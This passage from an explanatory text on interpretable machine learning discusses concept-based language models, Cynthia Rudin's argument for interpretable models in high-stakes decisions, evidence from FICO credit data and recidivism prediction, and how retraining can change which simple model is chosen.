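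The match between concepts and their names held steady, which is encouraging for fine-tuning, but it is an average over many concepts, so individual concepts could have changed in opposite directions. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts nearly doubled during instruction tuning, which makes their contributions harder to separate. None of these figures come from comparing models trained from scratch. That comparison would require training several models with different seeds and checking whether the same concepts contribute most to the same outputs. The same test would work for the curves of an additive network.

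### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known argument for building models this way comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argued that a separate explanation of a complex model cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is wrong about the model in one case in ten may be unacceptable in decisions about bail or credit.

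Rudin also disputed the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful attributes. One of her examples was a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal history that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. She expected accurate simple models to be common because the Rashomon set is usually large and likely to include some.

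On the FICO credit data, the merged linear models of Sudjianto and colleagues slightly outperformed the neural networks, which supports her on accuracy. The additive networks of Agarwal and colleagues extend the argument to curved relationships. But if inputs interact strongly, the lender has to include a term for the interaction or accept errors like those in the table of four scores.

Critics reply that many inputs, such as pixels, have no individual meaning. Rudin addressed this for images by building networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples. Such models need concepts or examples that people recognize, and the recent work on leakage shows that it is hard to keep a concept to its stated meaning. Madsen and colleagues showed that a language model with named concepts can compete with some open models from 2023 and 2024, but their model still depends on a residual and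 three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones.

Rudin argues mainly for honesty about the model in use, and does not promise that the next model will give the same reasons. If many simple models fit the data equally well, retraining may produce a different one. A bank could replace a rule about income with a rule about savings and lose no accuracy. But it could still see the change by reading both models before it refused anyone under the new rule.
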